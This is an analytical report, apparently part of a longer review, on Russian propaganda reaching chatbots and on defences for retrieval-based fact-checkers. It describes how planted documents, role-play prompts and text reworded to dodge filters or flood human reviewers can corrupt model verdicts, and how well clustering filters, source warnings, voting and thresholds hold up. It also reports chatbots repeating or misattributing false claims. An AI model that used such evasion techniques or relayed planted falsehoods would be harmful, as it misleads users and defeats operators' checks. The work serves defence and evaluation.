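The findings of NewsGuard and of Alyukov and colleagues on how often chatbots cite the network are closer than their headlines suggest. In NewsGuard's first audit, 12% of answers linked to false stories on the network, while in the Harvard study by Alyukov and colleagues, 8% cited the network at all. NDR's figure was two queries out of 30, or 7%. The findings differ much more on how often chatbots endorse a false claim, whatever source they cite.

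### Why the rates differ

CivilNet's role-play prompts asked the chatbot to act as, for example, a pro-Russian analyst and write an article based on the narrative. These prompts produced propaganda in 53.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for neutral questions. The average across the three question styles would be about 22%, even though someone who asked a plain question would have received a correct answer more than nine times in ten. NewsGuard's 33% and 35% are averages of this kind. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harder prompts on the grounds that some users want to confirm a belief or produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test them, but a single figure mixes the risk of misleading an honest user with the risk of helping a dishonest one.

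Leading questions may matter less than critics assume. In Armenia, they produced slightly less propaganda than neutral questions did, perhaps because an openly false premise is easier to recognise. The difference is about five answers, so it could easily be chance.

Alyukov and colleagues asked three general questions about widely debunked stories, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers cited the network. All 34 citations of the network came in answers to questions about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. Some of these questions closely matched stories that only the network had published. An audit's citation rate can therefore be high or low depending on how many obscure claims it includes.

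A false claim is easier to debunk once someone has published a fact-check, and NewsGuard points out that later replications of its audits may get better results for this reason. An informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) is consistent with this. Months after the March audit, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's published examples and linked to fact-checkers. Five of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues used also came from NewsGuard's report, which had already received wide coverage. But timing doesn't explain NewsGuard's own 33%, because some of the claims in that audit dated back to 2022.

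Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures. Centrum.cz describes a smaller test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but adopted Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers. He asked only seven questions, so the 29% is probably two answers. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which questions about China's government drew more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. The Harvard and NPR tests used only English, so their results may not apply to a fact-checker that works in Russian or Chinese.

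Researchers differ on what counts as repeating a false claim. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counts muddled answers as failures, and NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a warning. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether the answer confirmed the claim. About ten of the answers they classified as not supporting a false claim cited the Pravda network as one side of "conflicting reports". A stricter scorer might have counted those as failures.

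### Deliberate grooming or missing coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids, the gaps in reliable information that Du and colleagues found easy to exploit in the laboratory. When no newspaper has covered a claim, a search returns whatever else has been published about it. Alyukov's team reasons that if grooming were working, the network would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones.

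One weakness in this reasoning is that a successful grooming campaign would also have its clearest effects on obscure topics, since laboratory attacks work best where little honest evidence competes with the planted documents. The finding that citations cluster there therefore fits both explanations. A data void explains why the search ranks a page highly, while grooming would explain why someone put the page there. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes both as causes. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a void deliberately.

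The study's data count against one version of the grooming theory, in which the network's pages cause most false answers through live search. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited the network. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations of the network and mostly didn't endorse the claims. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Gemini might have retrieved the network's pages without listing them or learned the claims in training, but nothing in the study shows that it did.

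The study is also limited because its 416 answers come from only 13 questions. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but doesn't test any new claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their work preliminary and can't rule out that the chatbots hallucinated some of the false answers.

The Armenian case shows how hard it is to trace an answer to its source. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock musicians criticising the prime minister, and chatbots later said that famous artists had done so. But CivilNet reports that the chatbots named different artists, including the singer Serj Tankian, and it found no such criticism by them. The chatbots may have repeated an impression created by the videos, or they may have guessed from the wording of the question, which asked about artists in general.

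NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have misled it, or harder questions may have both more state-aligned coverage and fewer corrections, in which case the sources would accompany the failures without causing them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without the state-aligned sources in the search results. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they don't control what it searches.

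The disagreement affects what operators should do. Blocking the network's sites should help if the network is the cause, but if the cause is missing coverage, another bad source may take their place. Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 and switched to the network's posts on the Russian platform VK, according to The Decoder, although Alyukov and colleagues still found it citing the sites in April. A reliable article on the same subject would help in both cases. NPR reports research in which fact-checking articles greatly improved models' answers once they entered the training data, so corrections can influence models through training data, as propaganda can.

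### From chatbots to dedicated fact-checkers

All these tests used general chatbots or language models. The audits are directly relevant to people who use a chatbot as their fact-checker, including those who ask Grok about posts on X. For a dedicated tool, the results on neutral questions are a better guide than the combined rates, since users normally submit a claim and don't ask for an article by a pro-Russian analyst. Those results were fairly good, with 5% false answers in the Harvard study and 7.2% in Armenia.

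Even so, these rates may not carry over to dedicated fact-checking tools. People send fact-checkers the claims they are unsure about, and many of those are new or obscure. Reliable sources on such claims are scarce, and chatbots did worst on them. But a dedicated tool can compare sources, require a quotation for each step and abstain when the evidence is weak. None of the audits measured whether these safeguards help against real propaganda.

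The audits' scoring is also hard to apply to fact-checking tools. An answer that presents "conflicting reports" counts as a failure in one audit but not in another. Given the same evidence, a fact-checking tool might return a verdict of "not enough evidence", which would be harmless for an unverifiable rumour but wrong for a claim that good sources refute.

Exposure also depends on where the tool searches. One that reads only Wikipedia won't retrieve the network's own sites, although the NDR journalists warn that the network also exploits Wikipedia. A compliance tool that reads only a supplier's files won't encounter the network. For tools that search the whole web, general search results give a rough idea of the risk. NPR found that ordinary search results failed to challenge false claims more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries shown above those results. Google's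 summaries debunked most of the claims and Microsoft Bing's did not, so products that summarise web pages can differ widely in how well they resist the same propaganda.

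## Which defences against planted evidence hold up?

Anyone can publish on the open web, so a fact-checker that searches it will sometimes retrieve planted documents. Most defences therefore act after retrieval. The tool can check who published a passage, discard passages that look suspicious, or judge each passage separately so that a few false ones can't decide the verdict.

### Warning the model about a source

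Schlichtkrull tested whether language models would pass misleading material on to a user, and whether a warning would stop them. In each of 60 invented scenarios, a model was helping someone with a task and came across a document, such as an advert for an investment scheme that claimed returns of 8–12% a month. The model was then asked whether to pass the information on. The scenarios covered charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products, with ten on each.

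Without protection, the 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Schlichtkrull then added a one-sentence refutation of the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both.

| Share of misleading documents passed on | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
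| Grok-3 | 91.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

With both additions, eight models passed on none of the documents, and Command R+ passed on the most, at 31.7%. The source warning worked better than the fact-check on every model, possibly because it casts doubt on the whole document rather than one statement. Larger models had no clear advantage. Without protection, the largest Llama model passed on 95% of the documents, compared with 78.3% for the smallest.

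These results show what a model can do with a good warning, but not whether a tool could find one. Schlichtkrull prepared a correct fact-check and a source assessment for every scenario and pasted them into the prompt. A real tool would have to search for them, often on the same web where the attacker publishes. It would also make mistakes. Schlichtkrull puts the accuracy of leading automated fact-checkers on real claims at only 60–65%.

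The experiment also included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Schlichtkrull notes that earlier research found the Llama models generally cautious. The models may have assessed the warnings, or rejected any document that came with one. If a tool rejected documents in this way, an attacker could discredit an honest newspaper by publishing false warnings about it.

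A general instruction to be sceptical helped much less than a specific warning. The official prompt for Grok on X includes advice such as "do not blindly trust sources". Grok-3 relayed 65% of the documents with that prompt and 70% when Schlichtkrull removed the advice, a difference of three scenarios. The advice helped more when Grok also had a fact-check to use, lowering the rate from about a third to 23.3%.

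Fake charities were the hardest case. Without protection, the models passed along 99.5% of them. People give most just after a disaster, when nobody has had time to write about a new charity, so a tool that looked it up might find only the charity's own website.

A tool can check older rumours against databases of published fact-checks, which Schlichtkrull recommends because false claims often recur. It can also run a second search about the publisher and have a model summarise the results. But an attacker who takes over an expired web domain could inherit its good reputation and any rating attached to it. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could insert malicious content into widely used data collections for under $60, partly by taking over such domains.

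Nobody has yet shown how well source checks work against the strongest attacks on fact-checkers. Wu and colleagues ran experiments with one of these attacks, ADMIT, which tests its documents against genuine evidence before planting them. Their experiments gave the fact-checking tool no publisher or date to check.

### Filters for lookalikes and outliers

A filter can compare the retrieved passages with one another instead of investigating their sources. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter based on the assumption that documents written by one attacker for one question will resemble each other. It sorts the passages into two clusters according to the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and flags an unusually tight cluster as suspect. TrustRAG then compares the remaining passages with what the language model learned in training. *SeCon-RAG* (2025)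 applies a similar filter before the tool selects its top-k passages, then checks for conflicts among the remaining passages.

This assumption fits PoisonedRAG, which attaches the same claim to every document it plants. It fits Fact2Fiction less well, because that attack writes documents for different sub-questions. He et al. tested a two-cluster filter against both attacks, with about eight planted documents per claim. On the fact-checker DEFAME, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33.5% to 10.0%, but Fact2Fiction's only from 42.4% to 26.0%. On InFact, PoisonedRAG's rate fell from 35.8% to 13.9% and Fact2Fiction's from 46.0% to 26.6%.

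The filter prevented about two in five of the verdict reversals that the attack achieved without it, so the conclusion by He and colleagues that current defences are ineffective against their attack is too harsh. The filter helped less when every wrong answer is counted, including "not enough evidence". Fact2Fiction still spoiled 47.2% of DEFAME's verdicts with the filter on, down from 55.8%. Some of these errors may have come from the filter deleting honest evidence, but He and colleagues don't report how it performed without an attack.

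*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents another filter, RAGDefender. It groups passages by shared words and treats the densest group as suspect, then uses a score for how isolated each passage is to decide which to remove. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, it lowered the attack success rate on a Gemini model from 89% to as little as 2%. Most of the retrieved passages in that test were false, so a large group of similar passages was a good sign of an attack.

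GLAD, the filter that Qazi and colleagues developed, looks for the opposite pattern. It assumes that honest passages about a claim resemble one another and that a planted passage, which contradicts them, stands apart. For each of 20 retrieved passages, it calculates

suspicion from meaning = 1 − average cosine similarity to the other 19 passages.

GLAD then sorts the passages into three clusters by the words they use and treats the largest cluster as honest. It gives each passage a second suspicion score, which is higher the farther the passage is from the centre of the largest cluster and the smaller the passage's own cluster is. GLAD scales both scores from 0 to 1, averages them, and keeps the ten least suspicious passages.

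Qazi and colleagues compared the filters on two collections of real claims with evidence from the web, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six). A language model wrote five false but fluent sentences for every training claim. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

| | Planted sentences detected, RAWFC | Planted sentences detected, LIAR-RAW | F1 score, LIAR-RAW |
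|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 0.27 |
| Attack, no filter | – | – | 0.13–0.14 |
| RAGDefender | 27–29% | 35–38% | 0.14–0.15 |
| TrustRAG | 68–72% | 54–55% | 0.20–0.23 |
| GLAD | 85–86% | 70–72% | 0.24 |

The ranges cover two retrieval models. F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and accounts for both missed cases and false assignments for each label.

The largest relative drop in F1 reported in the study is 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148, in a single run on LIAR-RAW. Five further runs on that collection also showed a loss of about half. On RAWFC the average loss was about 7%, no larger than the ordinary variation between some runs.

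The experiment also differs from the attacks described so far because Qazi and colleagues added the false sentences only to the evidence used to train the model that gives the verdict. At test time, the model read clean evidence. The study therefore measures how badly a tool learns from poisoned examples, and whether GLAD can protect a trained tool from newly planted documents remains untested. A company that trains its own fact-checking model on web pages risks training it on poisoned examples, while one that uses a ready-made language model mainly faces newly planted documents.

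GLAD's 70–86% removal rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter always deletes half of the passages, and random deletion would remove about 50% of the planted ones. If four of the 20 passages are planted and GLAD catches three, it also deletes seven of the 16 honest ones. That did little harm in this test, where filtering clean evidence changed F1 by at most 0.012, but it could do more harm where a verdict depends on one unusual passage.

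If RAGDefender also removed half of the passages, as the study's set-up suggests, it did worse than random deletion would have. Qazi and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of their fakes, since earlier filters targeted clumsier text. The proportion of planted sentences probably matters too, because RAGDefender treats a dense group as suspect, and when planted sentences are in the minority, the dense group is likely to be genuine. The comparison with TrustRAG is complicated in a similar way, because Qazi and colleagues describe TrustRAG as removing the smaller cluster, while its own description emphasises density.

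The tool's operator doesn't know whether planted passages will be a minority or a majority. If eight of ten retrieved passages come from one attacker, GLAD may keep the planted cluster and delete the two genuine passages as outliers. If only one is planted, TrustRAG has no group of similar planted passages to find. An attacker who knows which filter a tool uses can choose how many documents to plant accordingly.

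### Why checking the style of a passage fails

Some filters examine each passage alone. Wu and colleagues tested one such filter, a fake-news detector called FakeWatch, on 500 ADMIT passages and 500 honest ones from each of four collections. It classified nearly all of the ADMIT passages as real news. These passages read like journalism and mixed true statements with false ones.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, did no better. It can expose the garbled strings that some older attacks produce, but ADMIT and Fact2Fiction produce ordinary prose. In Wu and colleagues' test, perplexity had an AUC of 0.23, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the planted passages usually looked more natural than the genuine ones. A filter that flagged smooth writing instead would do better on this data, but it would also penalise well-edited newspapers, and an attacker could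 evade it by writing less smoothly.

He and colleagues also found that the perplexity scores of planted and honest evidence largely overlapped. Both studies are vague about how they calculated these scores. They name cl100k_base, a scheme for splitting text into pieces, which can't estimate how likely a text is without a language model. The conclusion is still plausible, because there is no obvious reason why one language model would give another's fluent prose a high perplexity score.

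Checking how many words passages share also failed to expose ADMIT's planted passages. When one passage in ten was planted, pairs that included it overlapped about as much as pairs of honest passages. This happens because the model that writes ADMIT's planted passages first reads honest passages on the claim.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that any defence based only on surface text works in "exactly the space the attacker controls". This objection also partly applies to the cluster filters, because a passage's embedding is calculated from its text. An attacker can't choose the embedding directly, but can rewrite the passage until the filter no longer flags its embedding.

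### Giving each passage a vote

Voting limits how much each planted passage can influence the verdict, without requiring the tool to identify which passages are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced one such design, RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the language model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A planted passage can change its own group's answer but can't influence how the model reads passages in other groups.

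Combining free-text answers is difficult because "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" name the same mountain. A fact-checker has an easier task, since it can count fixed labels. Suppose it retrieves ten passages about a false claim and judges each one separately. Six refute the claim, one supports it, and three say nothing useful. The attacker's documents then push refuting passages out of the top ten:

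| Planted passages | Refuting | Supporting | Silent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Refuted |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Refuted |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Refuted |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Supported |

Each planted passage removes a refuting vote and adds a supporting one, so it shrinks the margin by two. With *R* refuting votes, *S* supporting votes and *m* planted passages, the correct verdict is certain to hold as long as

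*R* − *m* > *S* + *m*, or *m* < (*R* − *S*) / 2.

Here the original margin is five, so in the worst case the tool can withstand two planted passages but not three. If three planted passages displaced the silent ones instead, the vote would still be six to four for the correct verdict.

The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted passages are, which no filter can ensure. But it depends on how many of them the tool retrieves, which the attacker influences. ADMIT's planted documents almost always reached the top-k results and cost about a cent each. If nobody has published reliable evidence on a claim, genuine passages give the correct verdict no lead, and one planted passage can decide the result. Retrieving 20 passages instead of ten wouldn't increase the lead if the extra ten didn't address the claim.

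Wu and colleagues tested voting as a defence against ADMIT, using GPT-4o. The success rates they list for ADMIT without a defence match those for five planted documents among ten retrieved passages. One version gave every passage a vote. Another sorted the passages into three groups by similarity and gave each group a vote. In a third, "consolidate-then-select", the model also wrote a passage from memory, grouped it with the retrieved ones, and chose the answer of the group it was most confident in.

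| ADMIT's success rate | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| One vote per passage | 93% | 78% | 98% | 87% |
| One vote per group | 54% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| Consolidate-then-select | 33% | 47% | 62% | 43% |

Giving every passage a vote made the attack more successful. Probably all five planted passages voted the same way, while some of the five genuine ones contained nothing definite about the claim. Without voting, the model could weigh one detailed genuine passage against several planted ones. This result doesn't contradict the guarantee, because no margin could withstand five planted passages out of ten.

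Voting by group worked better, probably because similar planted passages often ended up in the same group and shared one vote. Using what the model had learned in training helped most on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia. It would probably help less with a rumour from the same morning, since the training data would contain little about it. Even in the best result in the table, the attack succeeded 33% of the time.

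In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 69% of the time, far more often than attacks on RAGDefender. The same reasoning explains this result, because the planted passages outnumbered the genuine ones four to one and RobustRAG's guarantee couldn't apply.

Voting has a further weakness when the evidence for a claim is spread over several passages. Checking the Acme claim takes three passages, on the founder's name, her birthplace and the country it is in. None of them is enough to produce a vote alone, so a single planted page that says the founder was born in Spain would win by one vote to none. Putting more passages in each group might keep the three together, but one planted passage could then spoil more honest evidence. A tool could instead split the claim into questions and hold a vote on each, although an attacker could target the question with the fewest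 honest answers.

Votes also need to come from independent sources. Schlichtkrull cites research showing that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together. If every website had a vote, the Pravda network could cast several votes by publishing copies of one article on different sites. A tool would have to recognise copies, including translations, and count them as one vote.

### Defences published in 2026

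*TRIS* (2026) combines several checks, on the theory that a planted document must do several things at once to succeed. It must match the search, contain text that attracts retrieval and text that carries the false answer, and steer the model towards that answer. A document that does one of these well may still be detected by a check on another.

On three sets of general questions, with 50 passages retrieved for each question, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76%, so the tool still gave many wrong answers even though the defence blocked most of the ones the attacker had chosen.

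*TRIS* also reports results for an attacker who knew the design and reworded the text that attracts retrieval. On one question set, this attack succeeded 32% of the time, and a final consistency check reduced that to 15%. Tests of other filters often assume instead that the attacker doesn't know about them. Qazi and colleagues call this the easier setting and suggest that an attacker who knew about GLAD could copy the vocabulary of honest passages to make planted passages look less isolated.

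*RAGuard* (2026) states more openly than most papers how little its results prove. Its main defence checks how the answer changes when the tool removes some of the passages. The tests covered one collection of questions, with one run per condition. The planted documents worked against dense retrieval but, even without a defence, almost never worked when the tool used BM25, which matches words. But BM25 ranked every ADMIT document in the top five, so this result doesn't show that it protects a fact-checker.

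Neither TRIS nor RAGuard reports results on fact-checking. The questions they use usually have a short answer that many pages state, while a disputed claim may have evidence on both sides. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists hardening AI verification tools against manipulation as an open problem.

On present evidence, an operator's best option is to combine defences that fail for different reasons. For example, a tool could look up the publisher of each decisive passage, merge copies, and count votes by independent source. An attacker would then have to obtain several credible-looking sources instead of writing several similar pages. No study has tested this combination against ADMIT or Fact2Fiction, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

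### Costs to honest users and sources

Some defences slow the tool down considerably. The consistency check in *TRIS* adds 16 to 19 seconds to each question, and voting on ten passages separately needs about ten model calls instead of one. A user waiting for a chatbot's reply would notice the delay, but it would matter less in a system that drafts notes for later review. GLAD needs much less computation because it reuses the embeddings from retrieval and runs no further model.

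Schlichtkrull notes that journalists often cite cost as a reason not to adopt automated fact-checking, and suggests reserving the full investigation for important claims. But an attacker could then word a claim to seem trivial.

Filters and votes can also suppress correct but unusual evidence. In the Acme example, the passage placing Alder in France uses different words from the passages about the company, so GLAD might delete it as an outlier. The first accurate report to contradict a widely repeated rumour would look suspicious for the same reason. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping deleted passages available for review, or by having the tool abstain when one well-sourced passage contradicts the majority.

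Source checks tend to favour publishers that others have already written about. A new local newspaper may have no more public record than a fake one, and a small laboratory may look less credible than a famous company even when its test report is sound. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, and warns that such biases probably carry over into fact-checking data. A tool that treated these biases as evidence could systematically exclude people who already struggle to be heard. To limit this, the tool should distinguish "unknown" sources from "unreliable" ones, and search further when a record is missing instead of rejecting the source.

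## Where should the threshold for flagging be set?

Compliance tools and source filters often score each document, and the operator has to choose a threshold above which the tool flags it. A fact-checking tool also needs a confidence threshold for giving a verdict. A lower flagging threshold catches more violations but also flags more documents that comply.

Two rates describe this trade-off. The detection rate is the share of bad documents that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good documents that it flags. Neither shows how likely a particular flag is to be correct, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all documents that are bad.

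### Why most flags are false

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a regulator receives 10,000 filings and 100 of them break a rule. At a low threshold, the tool detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant filings. That produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags are correct. At a high threshold, it detects 70% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant filings, which produces 70 correct flags and 99 false ones. Most flags are still false because compliant filings outnumber violations by 99 to one.

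Now suppose half the violators disguise their filings, for example by avoiding words that raise the score. The tool detects only 40% of the disguised filings at the low threshold and 20% at the high one.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High threshold | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
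| Low threshold, half disguised | 65 | 35 | 495 | 12% |
| High threshold, half disguised | 45 | 55 | 99 | 31% |

The disguise doesn't change the number of false alarms, so total flags at the low threshold fall only from 585 to 560. An operator watching that total could mistake the small drop for better compliance, even though the tool now misses 35 violations instead of 10.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

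The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Say that a false alarm costs 1 unit, for the reviewer's time and the delay, and a missed violation costs 50. If a filing has a probability *p* of being a violation, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × 1 on average and clearing it costs *p* × 50. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × 50 is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In general, the tool should flag a filing when

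*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. If a review costs 1 unit even when the flag is correct, the threshold in the example becomes 1/50, almost the same as before. A threshold of 2% means flagging many filings that are probably fine. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

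Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 416 flags, of which 20 (4.8%) are correct. This is well above the required 2%, so the low threshold is better, with a total loss of 995 units against 1,599 for the high one. If the loss from a miss were only 10 units, the required probability would be 9%, and the high threshold would be better.

After half the violators disguise their filings, the low threshold is still the better choice because it catches 20 more violations than the high one. But its total cost rises to 2,245 units, and switching to the high threshold would not reverse that increase.

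The best threshold can also depend on how common attacks are assumed to be. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. It caught 95% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate and 58% at a 1% rate. The 10% setting gave the best guarantee when attacks could make up any share of the inputs, but the 1% setting was better when they made up at most 1%. That calculation counts every error equally, so an operator who considers a miss 50 times as harmful as a false alarm might still prefer a higher false-alarm rate.

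### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule only works if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the filings with a score of 2% really are violations, and many scores aren't calibrated. Suppose the developer trained the tool on equal numbers of violations and compliant filings, but only 1% of the regulator's filings are violations. The odds implied by each score are then 99 times too high. A score of 66% implies odds of about 2 to 1, which the correction reduces to about 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. The regulator should therefore flag filings that score above 66% rather than 2%. Elkan's formula for this adjustment assumes that only the base rate has changed.

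Language models also make the threshold harder to set, because their stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that models often fail to identify their own errors, so rewording their least confident answers to sound unsure was not a useful way to help people spot those errors. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) got better-calibrated scores by combining the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. *R2VC* (2026) instead trains a small separate model on 10,000 fact-checking examples to estimate how likely a verdict is to be correct. The tool answers "uncertain" if this estimate is below 0.60 or if an earlier score for the evidence is below 0.55.

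A threshold that works on test data may fail on real traffic even without an attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on curated harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. For one detector, MTK, the false-alarm rate rose to 11.6–27.2%, depending on the language model. At those rates, the regulator would get roughly 1,150 to 2,700 false alarms instead of 495.

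Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced false alarms, but the detectors then missed many attacks. On the model Llama 2, MTK's false-alarm rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. The attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

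Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects on detection. MTK on Llama 2 caught 11.4% of one type of jailbreak at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, but 100% at a rate of 7.6%. An average over many types of attack can hide a gap like this.

### When the attacker controls the score

Calibration assumes that new filings will contain violations at about the same rate as past filings with the same score. That assumption fails when violators learn how to lower their scores. Suppose that 1,000 of the filings cleared at the low threshold had a calibrated score of 1%, and that they included all ten missed violations. If the 25 violations that escape through disguise now get the same score, the group has 35 violations among 1,025 filings, or 3.4%. At that rate, the cost rule would flag every filing in the group, but the tool still reports 1% and clears them all.

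Researchers call the wider problem "performative prediction", which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a change in the population that follows from using a model to make predictions about it. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) designed a fraud system for Amazon to keep adapting, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response to its past decisions. To recalibrate, an operator has to find out which cleared items were bad, for instance by re-checking some of them. Watching for unusual scores isn't enough, because fraudsters can craft transactions that score like legitimate ones (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

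A lower threshold does not necessarily help. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tested two commercial moderation systems on toxic text disguised to get past software. Even the best thresholds gave limited protection, and large changes to the threshold made the systems much less accurate on ordinary text.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds on seven "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. The tasks included classifying contract clauses and company reports. The attacker could only add text to the evidence, and aimed for a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted how many attacks would pass a threshold of 0.85, below which a person would review the decision.

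The threshold worked fairly well on four models, where the attacker could get a confident wrong answer on only 0.3% to 4.9% of the decisions the model had originally made with confidence. On two others, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the figure was about one in five, and on the smallest type of model, GLiNER2.5, it was nearly nine in ten. The low figures may be too optimistic, because the attack stopped as soon as it produced the wrong answer and never tried to raise the model's confidence in it.

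### Abstaining and asking a person

An operator can use two thresholds instead of one. The regulator's tool could flag the 169 filings above the high threshold, clear the 9,415 below the low one, and send the 416 in between to a person. If no violations are disguised, this middle band contains 20 of them. A fact-checker can likewise abstain when its evidence is weak, though chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped doing so by August 2025.

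In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a fact-checker that could answer "uncertain". It answered 89 of 95 claims and got 97.8% of those right. The same language model with an ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 97.9% right. Both made two errors, so abstention left six claims unanswered without reducing the total number of mistakes. The claims were also easy, since the model got 96.8% right without any search. This makes the test a poor guide to how well abstention works on rumours with little evidence, where it should be most useful.

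Tools have been poor at recognising weak evidence on harder claims. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the second competition on AVeriTeC, the test set of real claims, scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they had too little evidence, while small models sometimes abstained even when they had enough.

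A separate check may work better than relying on the model to abstain. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave a model tax cases with missing or contradictory facts. When asked to calculate the tax, it abstained if facts were missing, but in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases it ignored the contradiction and gave the answer to the original case. When asked only to look for problems, it flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A compliance tool could run this check on a supplier's file before judging it, provided the check didn't also flag too many consistent files.

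People may not judge the middle band well either. About 95% of the regulator's 416 doubtful filings are compliant, so a reviewer could get used to approving them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) hypothesises that reviewers who mostly see one kind of case develop shortcuts that fail on the exceptions. It gives the example of an airport screener who has seen many harmless pointed objects and then lets a dangerous one through.

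### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker who can't get a false item cleared may still be able to make many items look doubtful. In the experiment by Birur and colleagues, attacks on confident decisions often failed to produce the intended answer. Depending on the model, 66% to 91% of these failed attacks still pushed the correct answer's probability below 0.85, which would have sent the decision to a reviewer.

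Suppose the regulator's staff can review 500 filings, which is enough for the usual 416. If an attacker adds 1,000 compliant filings that look doubtful, the queue grows to 1,416. Staff who picked 500 at random would find about seven of the 20 violations. Raising the threshold for automatic decisions would make this worse by adding more filings to the queue.

The damage then depends on what happens to the filings that nobody reviews. If the tool clears them after a deadline, the flood lets violations through, but if it holds them, honest filers have to wait. An abstention rate alone therefore can't show whether a system is acceptable, as *READY or Not* (2026) argues. A long queue also slows the tool's correction in the model described in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), where the tool learns the right answer to a doubtful case only after an expert has dealt with it.

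The evidence on flooding comes from the laboratory, and none of the Brazilian court cases involved it. Flooding should be easier on a social network, where one person can run many accounts, than in a procurement system whose suppliers are known. An operator can limit how many items each submitter has in the queue, group near-identical items, and review the potentially most harmful items first.

### Secret, random and separate thresholds

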